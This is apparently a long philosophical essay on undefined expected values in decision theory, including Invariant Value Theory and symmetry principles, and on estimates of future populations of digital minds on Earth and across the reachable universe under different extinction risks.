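Mark Colyvan argued in 2006 that whether to play the Pasadena game is an ill-posed question, which *Perplexing expectations* (2006) disputes. His answer would be easier to accept if undefined expectations arose only in invented games. If the value of the future is undefined, however, expected value cannot rank any two real options. Wilkinson tests proposed repairs on five choices:

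- choosing between two breakfast cereals, with no evidence that either will affect the distant future differently
- saving a child's life, with no effect on the prospects for the distant future
- campaigning for better political institutions, which makes a good future more likely if humanity survives
- raising the chance that humanity survives long enough to found isolated settlements
- doing several of these things at once.

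The two cereals should rank as equal, and saving the child and campaigning should each rank above doing nothing. Raising the chance of survival should rank above doing nothing if good futures are more likely than bad ones.

A minimal approach uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some levels. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that this principle can reproduce most of the plausible advice of expected value when people are uncertain enough about the background value of the world, while avoiding most of its paradoxes. Stochastic dominance favours saving the child and campaigning. It does not settle the choice about survival, although Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that it does. Raising the chance of survival makes both very good and very bad futures more likely,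 so neither option dominates.

Relative Expectation Theory, which develops Colyvan's idea of averaging the differences between two games, ranks more options. It compares the outcomes of two options at each percentile, such as median with median, and averages the differences. Saving a child adds the same amount at every percentile, so the average difference is that amount and the theory favours saving the child. It also favours campaigning. Wilkinson rejects the theory because it cannot compare a prospect whose expected value is undefined with a guaranteed outcome of zero, and so cannot rank options that change the chance of survival.

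Wilkinson also rejects Kenny Easwaran's Weak Expectation Theory, which values a game at the number that the average prize would almost certainly approach over many plays. The Aquila game has no such number, so the theory ranks none of the five pairs. In this game, the average prize becomes more spread out as the number of plays grows, roughly in proportion to that number. Wilkinson says that the average is as spread out as a single prize, which is true of the Agnesi game but not of the Aquila game.

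In *Flummoxing expectations* (2024), Wilkinson defends an extension called Invariant Value Theory. It removes the same small fraction of the probability from the top and bottom of an option's distribution, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as the fraction shrinks to zero. In the Aquila game, the remaining good and bad outcomes always cancel, so the value is zero. When good futures are more likely than bad ones, the result can grow without bound. Wilkinson therefore adds a relative version, which subtracts one option's outcomes from the other's at each percentile before removing the extremes. With this addition, the theory ranks all five pairs.

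In a 2022 draft, Wilkinson claimed that no earlier extension could compare such options. The published paper accepts that some can, including Christopher Meacham's Difference Minimising Theory. Easwaran's Principal Value Theory leaves out outcomes above a certain size instead of a fraction of the probability. A footnote in the published paper first credits this theory with three of the five choices and then with all five. When good futures are more likely than bad ones, the truncated expectation of an Aquila-type game grows without limit as the cutoff rises, so the theory gives no finite value to compare.

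### Objections to Invariant Value Theory

Leaving out equal fractions at the top and bottom may seem arbitrary, since leaving out twice as much at the bottom would give many options different values. Wilkinson replies that only equal fractions give a symmetric prospect the value at its centre, which seems right to anyone who finds expected value plausible.

A more serious objection is that the relative version violates Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of the same third prospect. Two invented policies show the violation. Policy A gives a 45% chance of a good future of multiplying settlements, a 5% chance of an equally large bad one and a 50% chance of early extinction, which counts as zero. Policy B gives a 52.5% chance of a good future, a 17.5% chance of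 a bad one and a 30% chance of extinction.

If the number of settlement-years had any finite limit, expected value would favour A, because good futures are 40 percentage points more likely than bad ones under A and only 35 points more likely under B. With no limit and outcomes like those of the Aquila game, the relative version of Invariant Value Theory favours B. The chance of a good total above v is then proportional to the chance of a good future divided by √v, so the total at a given percentile near the top of the distribution is proportional to the square of the chance of a good future. Subtracting the corresponding square for bad futures gives 0.45² − 0.05² = 0.2 for A and 0.525² − 0.175² = 0.245 for B.

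Suppose a fair coin decides whether the chosen policy takes effect or humanity gets a bad future of the same kind for certain. The figures become −0.225 for A and −0.276 for B, so the theory favours A. Wilkinson accepts that his theory violates Independence, and cites an earlier proof that any theory satisfying Independence must give up some other very plausible condition.

Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) keeps Independence but reaches the opposite conclusion about the two policies. It adds a symmetry principle, under which swapping every gain for an equal loss, and every loss for an equal gain, should reverse the ranking of any two options. A prospect symmetric around zero is then exactly as good as zero. Under policy A, the 5% chance of a bad future cancels 5 points of the chance of a good one, leaving a 40% chance of a good future and a 60% chance of zero. Policy B leaves a 35%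 chance of a good future and a 65% chance of zero, so A is better by stochastic dominance.

Goodsell's reasoning seems more convincing here, since A is also better under every finite limit. The disagreement over these two policies disappears if the founding and failure rates are uncertain as described earlier. Extreme totals are then proportional to the chance of a good future instead of its square, and Invariant Value Theory also favours A.

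The symmetry principle also gives exact values to games whose values the standard axioms don't determine. Hájek and Nover report in *Complex Expectations* that Terrence Fine proved that any finite value for the Pasadena game is consistent with those axioms. Goodsell's principles, together with a continuity condition, give it a value of ln 2, about 0.69.

The alternating St Petersburg game is an easier example. Its prizes are −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After the first toss, a player has either lost 2 or faces the same game with every prize multiplied by −2. If the original game were worth more than −1/2, the multiplied game would be worth less than 1, so the original would be worth less than half of −2 plus half of 1, which is −1/2. This is a contradiction, and supposing that the game is worth less than −1/2 leads to one in the same way. Goodsell proves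 that his principles are consistent. They require any two options to be comparable, but they do not provide a formula for every comparison.

Under the relative version of Invariant Value Theory, if good futures are more likely than bad ones, any increase in the chance of reaching a future of multiplying settlements outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Raising that chance by one in a trillion would be better than saving a billion lives for certain, and so would increasing the share of good futures by the same amount. Wilkinson finds this surprising but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies it. If bad futures were more likely, even a tiny increase in the chance of survival would be worse than any finite loss under the theory.

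### Giving less weight to extreme outcomes

We could avoid undefined expectations by giving up the assumption that each additional life counts equally in risky choices. Extra value could instead count for less the better the future already is, and extra harm could count for less the worse the future already is. If the weights fall fast enough, extreme outcomes no longer dominate, and we can rank all five pairs by their expected weighted value.

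Wilkinson uses the square root as an example, so that a future with a hundred times as much value counts for only ten times as much. This is not quite enough for the Aquila game, because it leaves extreme outcomes about as common as in the Agnesi game, and the expectation is still undefined. A cube root is enough, and a square root would be too if uncertain founding and failure rates were the only source of the problem.

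No single root of the population size gives a defined expectation in every version of the settlement model. If the risk of a disaster that affects every settlement is a tenth of what would offset the growth in settlements, even the tenth root leaves the expectation undefined. Limiting how much any future can count always gives a defined expectation.

Wilkinson is reluctant to abandon risk neutrality. People's attitudes to ordinary risks would not supply a weighting of the required shape, so the weighting would have to come from elsewhere. He also thinks it may be a mistake to choose an attitude to risk because it helps with difficult cases, when simple cases give clearer guidance. And several arguments, including a theorem by John Harsanyi, support risk neutrality in moral decisions. He grants that every extension of expected value might fail under more complicated models of the future, which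 would strengthen the case for abandoning it.

His earlier paper *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) describes the costs of refusing to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a modest benefit for certain. Anyone who refuses must turn down some attractive trade-offs, and must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices must also depend on distant events they cannot affect. If the weight of an additional good life depends on how much good the world already contains, for example, the best policy today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

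## Digital minds on Earth's computers

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and whose welfare would count morally, might multiply on Earth within a few years, whereas settlements in distant galaxies would take thousands of years or more to multiply. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, low human fertility would no longer limit the total population, which could grow many times faster than any human population has.

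### How digital minds could multiply

Producing a human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing. A computer can copy software quickly and exactly, and a copy of an adult mind would be an adult from the start. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

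Growth in the number of digital minds would depend on the supply of hardware instead of the number of births. As long as a digital mind earns more than its computer costs to build and run, someone has a reason to build another computer and copy the mind onto it. The population could grow exponentially, or faster, until natural resources or some other constraint limited growth. Competition among the copies would push their wages down toward the cost of running them. As in the Malthusian model, the population would eventually grow only as fast as its carrying capacity.

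Earth's carrying capacity could be far higher for digital minds than for humans. Computing has become much cheaper over time, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that running a digital mind will eventually cost much less than feeding and housing a person. They imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

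Digital minds could also think faster than humans, perhaps thousands of times faster with enough hardware, because computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom argue that how much life a mind has should be measured by the time it experiences. By that measure, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live a thousand years in each calendar year. But extra speed requires extra hardware, roughly in proportion at first and more than in proportion near the limits of technology. A given stock of chips could therefore produce about the same number of person-years by running a few fast minds or many slow ones.

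Digital minds might not fill the available hardware. Thorstad criticises forecasts that assume humans will live at carrying capacity, since people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He thinks digital populations might behave differently, because designers could program them to value expansion. But designers could also program them not to copy themselves. If people create digital minds only for particular purposes, their number will depend on demand for them.

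### Estimates of demand and supply

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds people will want and how many the world's chips could run. He counts AI systems that have enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. He doesn't try to determine which of these systems would be conscious, so his figures count candidates for moral concern, and anywhere from none to all of them could have real welfare.

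Shiller estimates demand by going through possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, researchers, office workers and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each use, he guesses when a workable product will appear, how many potential customers it will have, how fast they will adopt it and what share of the products will have minds in his sense. He expresses these guesses as ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from them. For example, he gives a 50% chance that no workable robot pet ever appears. If one does, he guesses that it will arrive around 2028 to 2032 and that between 10% and 30% of its potential customers will eventually buy it.

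| Year | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

*Shiller's estimates of the number of digital minds, added up across all uses.*

Shiller's summary of these results is that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The mean is in the hundreds of millions by 2030, but the median doesn't reach that range until about 2035.

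The mean is also the most reliable column. Shiller adds up each column across the different uses, which is correct for means but not for medians. A use with less than a 50% chance of existing has a median of zero, so it adds nothing to the median total, even though one of several such uses may well succeed. Adding the 97.5th percentiles makes the total too high, because the uses are unlikely to all do extremely well at once. The expected population also depends on the mean, since it is an average over possible futures.

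Shiller estimates the supply of digital minds by multiplying the world's AI computing power by the share that might run them, then dividing by the computing power each mind needs. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had sold over 3.5 million of its latest processors. Shiller scales this up to a world output of about 5 million, which adds roughly 10²² FLOP/s a year. He thinks the share used to run digital minds will most likely be between 0.001% and 0.1%.

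The computing power each mind needs is much harder to guess. One estimate puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A small language model from 2023, Llama-2 7B, needs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to process 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and Shiller thinks a better design of that size might be enough for a mind. Using the small model's figure instead of the brain's makes the estimated population about 700 times larger. In his moderate scenario, with 0.01% to 0.1% of computing power going to digital minds, the world could run between 60,000 and 440 million at once in 2030, and between 3 million and 23 billion in 2050.

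Shiller concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, since most of them would be idle most of the time. That is plausible if each mind needs no more computing power than a small language model. If each needs as much as a human brain, running the 12 billion minds in his mean estimate for 2050 continuously would take more than a third of all computing power in the moderate scenario.

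The two methods also share many uncertainties. For example, neither shows whether AI workers will have anything like a personality or just be very capable tools. Companies might prefer tools, partly because a workforce of person-like AIs would look uncomfortably like slavery.

### What experts forecast

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined digital minds more strictly than Shiller did, requiring a capacity for subjective experience and welfare that could rise or fall at least roughly as much as a typical human's.

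The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median respondent put the chance of their creation at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Respondents then estimated how long digital minds as a group would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. A group's welfare capacity is how much good or harm can happen to it.

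| Humans matched | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean time, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much longer because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or millennia. Including the people who answered "never" would make them even longer.

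Respondents who expected fast growth often pointed out that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first digital mind could therefore run thousands or millions of copies almost immediately. One argument in the survey was that a trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s, and that equivalent computing power might exist when the first digital mind appears. Only the most optimistic of Shiller's five scenarios exceeds that figure by 2050, and running the trillion minds would take about a third of the world's AI chips in that scenario. The argument relies on better algorithms to make up the difference, based on estimates that their efficiency triples every year.

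It also cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI training grows 4.6-fold each year. That rate can't simply be applied to the population of digital minds, because developers can enlarge their biggest training runs faster than the world's supply of chips grows. Shiller cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, which is still fast but amounts to only about 2.3-fold growth a year.

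Caviola and Saad did not survey a representative sample of experts. They recruited mainly through research groups and professional networks, and they warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important are probably overrepresented. A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers produced a similar estimate of timing, with 2050 as the median year by which AI has a 50% chance of having subjective experience. But that survey covered a narrower set of questions, so it provides less support for the forecasts of explosive growth.

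### What to count

Different ways of counting digital minds can give very different totals. If one AI model acts as a different virtual friend to each of a hundred people, we could count one mind or a hundred. Shiller counts a hundred, because he counts the relationships people have with the system, not the hardware behind them. Counting each model as one mind would give a tiny population that grew only when companies released new models.

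Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the original. The distinction matters less if we count person-years instead of people, because two copies that each run for a year and have different experiences live through two years between them, whether they are one person or two.

Counting person-years instead of lives also keeps the total from depending on how often minds are replaced. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that companies may routinely delete outdated minds and replace them with copies of the latest version. If companies replaced every mind once a day, there would be 365 times as many lives as if they did so once a year, but the same number of person-years. Frequent deletion could still be bad for the minds if dying early is a harm.

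To count person-years, we need to know how long each mind runs. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, because people don't spend much more time than that with friends. A billion virtual friends would add only about 36 million person-years a year. He expects a virtual researcher to work continuously and think ten times faster than a human, which adds ten person-years a year, the same as 280 virtual friends.

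The choice of measure affects which kinds of AI dominate the total. In the median projections, most digital minds are AIs with a social role, such as virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games. When Shiller weights the numbers by hours of activity and by how fully each kind shows his five traits, virtual friends and robot pets rank highest. In the mean projections, virtual employees, researchers and the inhabitants of simulations contribute the most, because although they may never exist in large numbers as minds, they could vastly outnumber the other kinds if they do.

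These less certain uses are also the ones that could keep growing. Demand for virtual friends depends on how many humans there are and how much spare time they have, so it will probably shrink if the human population does. Demand for research isn't limited in this way. Shiller also considers free agents, AI systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role. He expects few of them, but says some might reproduce if governments allowed it, which could lead to very large numbers. His demand model doesn't include this possibility.

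The choice of measure doesn't affect whether the expected total is finite if the measures stay in a fixed proportion to one another. If every mind runs for a tenth of the time, the total is a tenth as large. The choice matters only if the proportions keep changing. Suppose computing power grows tenfold and developers use all of it to make each mind ten times larger. The number of minds stays the same, but the amount of welfare grows if larger minds can have more of it. Most respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that individual digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would make up much of the total within ten years of the first digital mind.

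Doubts about whether digital minds would have welfare also have a limited effect. If the chance that they would is 10%, their expected contribution is a tenth of what it would be if we were certain. This reduces a finite total by at most a factor of ten and leaves an infinite total infinite. Lives can also be bad, and the survey found no consensus on whether digital minds' overall welfare will be positive, though respondents leaned slightly towards thinking it will.

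### The risk that would offset this growth

A rise from hundreds of millions of digital minds in 2032 to billions in 2050 could be tenfold or closer to a hundredfold. Tenfold growth over those 18 years is 13.6% a year. If growth continued at that rate forever, the expected total would be finite only if the yearly extinction risk was above 12%. Hundredfold growth is 29% a year and would require a risk above 22.6%.

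These risks are far higher than any considered so far for a lasting future. The chance of surviving the 18 years would have to be below 10% in the tenfold case and below 1% in the hundredfold case. At a risk of 12% a year, the chance of surviving a century would be less than three in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is equivalent to a risk of less than 0.2% a year.

Shiller's projections don't grow at a steady rate, however. Growth is very fast at first, then slows down:

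| Period | Yearly growth, median | Risk needed | Yearly growth, mean | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2035 | 121% | 55% | 57% | 36% |
| 2035–2040 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| 2040–2045 | 9.3% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| 2045–2050 | 8.9% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

*Growth rates calculated from Shiller's estimates, with the yearly extinction risk that would offset each if it lasted forever.*

The median forecasts in Caviola and Saad's survey imply even faster growth, though it slows over time. Collective welfare capacity rises a thousandfold between the first and second years, another thousandfold over the next three years, and another over the five after that. To offset this growth, the yearly extinction risk would have to be 99.9% in the first period, 90% in the second, and 75% in the third. Each median comes from a separate question, so together they may not match any one expert's forecast.

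### Growth that ends

Even at these rates, growth that ends can make the expected total larger but not infinite, just like the 200 years of 1% growth considered earlier:

| Yearly risk | No growth | Tenfold growth over 18 years, then steady | Hundredfold growth over 18 years, then steady | Growth of 13.6% a year forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,890 | 98,600 | infinite |
| 1% | 100 | 893 | 8,640 | infinite |
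| 10% | 10 | 37 | 236 | infinite |

*Expected person-years as a multiple of the starting population.*

At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, hundredfold growth makes the expected total almost a hundred times larger. Nearly all of that total comes after the growth ends, because the population then stays large for about a thousand years on average. At an annual risk of 10%, the same growth makes the total only about 24 times larger, because humanity has a 15% chance of surviving until the population reaches its peak.

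In the survey's most extreme median forecast, digital minds match a trillion humans after ten years. If they then stayed at that level, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the expected total would be about 10¹⁵ person-years. That is 125 times the expected total for eight billion people at the same risk, but it is still finite. At a constant risk, only endless exponential growth could make it infinite.

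### Whether hardware and energy will level off

Shiller's scenarios for computing power all slow down before 2050:

| Scenario | Yearly growth, 2030–2035 | Yearly growth, 2045–2050 | Computing power in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 5% | 0% | 10²³ |
| Rather conservative | 25% | 1% | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | 65% | 0.8% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rather optimistic | 94% | 2.6% | 4 × 10²⁶ |
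| Highly optimistic | 92% | 5.6% | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Shiller assumes this slowdown and doesn't show that it will happen. In the moderate scenario, for example, he supposes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles four times by the late 2030s and that chip production rises tenfold by 2032, to about $1 trillion a year. After that, neither grows further. He warns that AI could speed up hardware research, so the scenarios may be too low.

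The demand model has the opposite problem, because parts of it never level off. For robot pets, Shiller assumes that the number of potential customers grows at a constant rate of about 4% a year. Sales would therefore keep growing by 4% a year even after the product had reached its maximum share of those customers. If that growth continued forever, the yearly extinction risk would have to be above 3.8% to keep the expected population finite. But pet owners can't outnumber people, and the world's population is growing by less than 1% a year. The assumption introduces little error over a couple of decades, but it can't be used to project an endless future.

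Energy is a more reliable limit. Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity could power AI chips performing about 10²³ FLOP/s at present efficiency. The moderate scenario requires over 300 times as much computing power by 2050. Efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year, and another 17 years at that pace would close the gap without more electricity. Some respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected AI to reach energy limits around 2030, although new sources such as nuclear fusion might later raise those limits. Shiller doubts that power will be a major obstacle in this period, since 1% of the world's electricity costs less than $100 billion a year and governments and companies can build more power stations.

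Over longer periods, growth at these rates would exhaust any supply of energy on Earth. Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's electricity today and its consumption rises by 29% a year. After 18 years, it would use as much electricity as the world now generates, and after about 60 years it would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Making chips a million times more efficient would delay these dates by only 54 years. At 8.5% a year, the growth rate at the end of Shiller's mean projection, AI would reach the sunlight limit after about 190 years if efficiency did not improve.

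Other sources of growth would run out too. If digital minds started with 0.01% of all computing power, taking over the rest would multiply their number by 10,000. At 29% growth a year, that would take 36 years. Better software could reduce the computing power each mind needs, but not to zero.

The number of digital minds on Earth could grow much faster than the number of people for decades, perhaps for a century or two, but not forever. As long as the yearly extinction risk stays above some fixed minimum, the expected total number of them is finite. To keep growing for longer, they would need energy and materials from beyond Earth.

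## Digital minds across the reachable universe

The largest published estimates of the future population assume digital minds running on energy from stars. They multiply the number of lives a region could support at one time by how long it could support them. The highest estimate is 10⁵⁸ lives, which would be finite even if extinction risk were zero.

### How the largest estimates are built

Newberry begins with 11 billion people living on Earth for a million years. For the Solar System, he multiplies 11 billion by two billion, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. This gives 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹) people at a time. He then multiplies by the number of stars in the Milky Way and by the number of galaxies within reach. His durations are averages of rough lower and upper limits. For example, the Sun will shine steadily for another five billion years,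 so he allows half of that for a civilisation that never leaves the Solar System.

For digital minds, he assumes that 1% of the energy is available and that each mind needs about 20 watts, like a human brain. One percent of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁴ watts, enough to run 2 × 10²³ minds at once. One percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 85 trillion. (His own figure is 140 trillion, because a footnote divides by 12 watts instead of 20.)

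| Region | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ × 10⁸ = 10²⁷ | 10²³ × 10⁷ = 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ × 10¹¹ = 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe | 10³⁵ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁵⁴ |

*Newberry's estimates, as lives per century times the number of centuries, rounded to powers of ten.*

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill drew on this work in a 2021 paper. As Thorstad reports, their totals for biological lives on Earth, in the Solar System and in the Milky Way match those in the table.

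The biological figure for the Milky Way appears to be too low. Twenty quintillion people per star, times 100 billion stars, is 2 × 10³⁰ people at a time, not 10²⁵. Correcting this would raise the total from 10³⁶ to about 10⁴¹. The digital figures don't have this error, which is why digital minds seem to outnumber biological ones by ten thousand to one around the Sun but by a billion to one across the galaxy.

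Bostrom's *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), a passage from *Superintelligence*, gives a lower estimate for biological lives and a higher one for digital lives. For the biological estimate, Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. With 10²⁰ stars within reach, that allows 10³⁵ lives of a century each.

For digital minds, he imagines surrounding every star with solar collectors, a design called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The collectors power computers that work close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take. His estimate can be rebuilt in eight steps:

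| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Power of a star like the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Energy per operation, at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Operations per second around one star | 10⁴⁷ |
| Stars within reach | 10²⁰ |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Total operations | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations for one life (10¹⁸ a second for 100 years) | 10²⁷ |
| Lives | 10⁵⁸ |

*Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of the book, gives the same totals of 10⁸⁵ operations and 10⁵⁸ lives.

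The number of minds a star can support depends heavily on how efficient they are. In Bostrom's estimate, a mind runs on about 3 milliwatts and a star supports 10²⁹ minds, roughly half a million times as many as in Newberry's estimate. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* falls in between, with 10²⁶ minds per star, based on 10⁴² operations per second around each star and 10¹⁶ per second for each mind.

Nobody knows how to build a Dyson sphere. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who expect such projects soon after AI research is automated should think harder about what building one would require. If Dyson spheres prove impractical, the future population will be smaller than these estimates, but that gives no reason to doubt that it is finite.

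### Why cosmic expansion limits the supply of matter

The accelerating expansion of the universe, which will isolate distant galaxies, also limits how much matter anyone leaving Earth can ever reach. Light travels a billion light-years in a billion years, while the distances still ahead of it grow. In the standard cosmological model, those distances will eventually grow by about 6% every billion years. On a map of the universe as it is today, each billion years of travel therefore covers about 6% less than the one before. The total distance on that map is 1 + 0.94 + 0.89 + … billion light-years, a geometric series that adds up to about 17 billion. A ship that left now at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is currently more than about 17 billion light-years away.

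If the universe expanded at a steady speed instead, the distances a traveller covered would shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the traveller could eventually reach any galaxy.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that there are between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ reachable stars, assuming that no other civilisation gets to them first. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach at most an eighth of the volume that light could. The number of settled stars would grow roughly with the cube of time at first and then level off.

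### A finite total without extinction

The total number of lives is the amount of matter, times the number of lives each unit of matter can support per century, times the number of centuries. If all three have upper limits, the total does too, whatever the extinction risk. Limits on only two of them are not enough, because a steady population that never ran out of energy and never faced any danger would add up to infinitely many lives, even if it never left Earth.

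Time is the hardest of the three to limit. The last stars will burn out after many trillions of years, but less than 0.1% of their mass will become starlight. Newberry mentions that feeding matter into black holes might release far more energy. Minds could also wait for the universe to cool, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information (the Landauer limit) falls in proportion to temperature. A reader of Bostrom's passage calculates that waiting could allow 10³⁰ times as much computation.

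Accelerating expansion limits this strategy too. It gives the universe a minimum temperature, far less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, so the energy needed for each operation eventually stops falling. The same reader cites Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations for any civilisation in an accelerating universe. At 10²⁷ operations per life, that is enough for about 10⁹³ lives.

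A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid the Landauer limit, but real computers make errors, and correcting an error erases information. If Krauss and Starkman's limit holds, none of the infinite expectations in earlier cases can arise, because endless doubling, a risk that falls to zero and settlements that multiply without end would all need room for more than 10⁹³ lives.

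### How much extinction risk reduces the total

Extinction risk still greatly reduces the expected total. Suppose a region supports K lives per century and the extinction risk is a constant r per century. If the region stayed usable forever, the formula for a steady population would give an expected total of K(1 − r)/r, which is less than K/r. If it is usable for only T centuries, the total is lower still and can't exceed KT. Thorstad uses this sum to recalculate the published estimates for biological lives. The last three rows below apply his method to Newberry's digital figures.

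| Scenario | Original estimate | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
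| Solar System, digital | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁷ |
| Reachable universe, digital | 10⁵⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴⁷ |

*Expected future lives, with r as the extinction risk per century.*

At these levels of risk, how long a region stays usable hardly matters. MacAskill assumes that Earth lasts 500 times as long as it does in his paper with Greaves, but the recalculated totals are the same.

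Even the recalculated totals are too high for large regions, because Thorstad generously assumes that each region is full from the start. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that settling the Milky Way would take around 100,000 years. If biological settlers filled it only then, the expected number of lives from that point on would be about 4 × 10²⁷ at an extinction risk of 0.1% per century and 4 × 10²² at 1%. At 20%, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10⁹⁷, so the expected number would be far below one. Reaching distant galaxies would require much lower risk. A ship might need ten billion years to reach one, and even at a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

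Newberry's totals are higher because his durations imply very low risks. An average duration of 2.5 billion years corresponds to a constant risk of one in 25 million per century. He expects a long future after settlement mainly because almost no known natural disaster could affect the whole Solar System, let alone several star systems. That reason doesn't apply to dangers that settlers create or bring with them, so the dispute again depends on whether human-made risk will fall.

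Someone unsure who is right should average the totals instead of the risks. A 1% chance that the digital total for the reachable universe is 10⁵⁴ contributes 10⁵² expected lives, far more than any of the recalculated figures. Newberry's headline estimate is only about 10³⁰ expected lives, which is consistent with his table only if the largest digital future has at most a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being realised. Yet he argues that it would be overconfident to dismiss either intergalactic settlement or digital people.

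### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument would make all of these large totals very improbable. Supporters of the argument infer that there is only a 10% chance that we are among the first tenth of all the people who will ever be born, and so a 10% chance that the total number of people will be more than ten times the number born so far. By the same reasoning, the chance that the total will be more than k times that number is 1/k.

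Newberry points out that this still makes the expected total infinite because, as in the St Petersburg game, a total twice as large is half as likely. A cap makes the expected total finite. If about 100 billion people have been born so far and the total can't exceed 10⁵⁴, the expected total is about 10¹³, only a hundred times the number so far. Raising the cap to 10⁹³ would roughly double the expected total.

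Newberry does not consider the argument a serious objection to his estimates. One common reply is that the more people are ever born, the more likely we were to be among them, which exactly cancels the effect of our place in the order of births. He also regards the argument as at most a starting point when we have no other evidence, and we do have other evidence about how many people the universe could support.

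### Whether the cap is certain enough

A cap on the number of lives makes the expected total finite only for someone certain of the cap, since any chance of an infinite expectation makes the overall expectation infinite. A civilisation might exceed the cap by creating new universes. Wilkinson notes that some versions of cosmology might allow this, either through a quantum process or by forming a black hole, and that the creators might be able to enter the "baby universe" for a time. The physics is far from settled. If each new universe could produce others, they would multiply like isolated settlements without running out of matter, and a disaster in one could not reach the rest.

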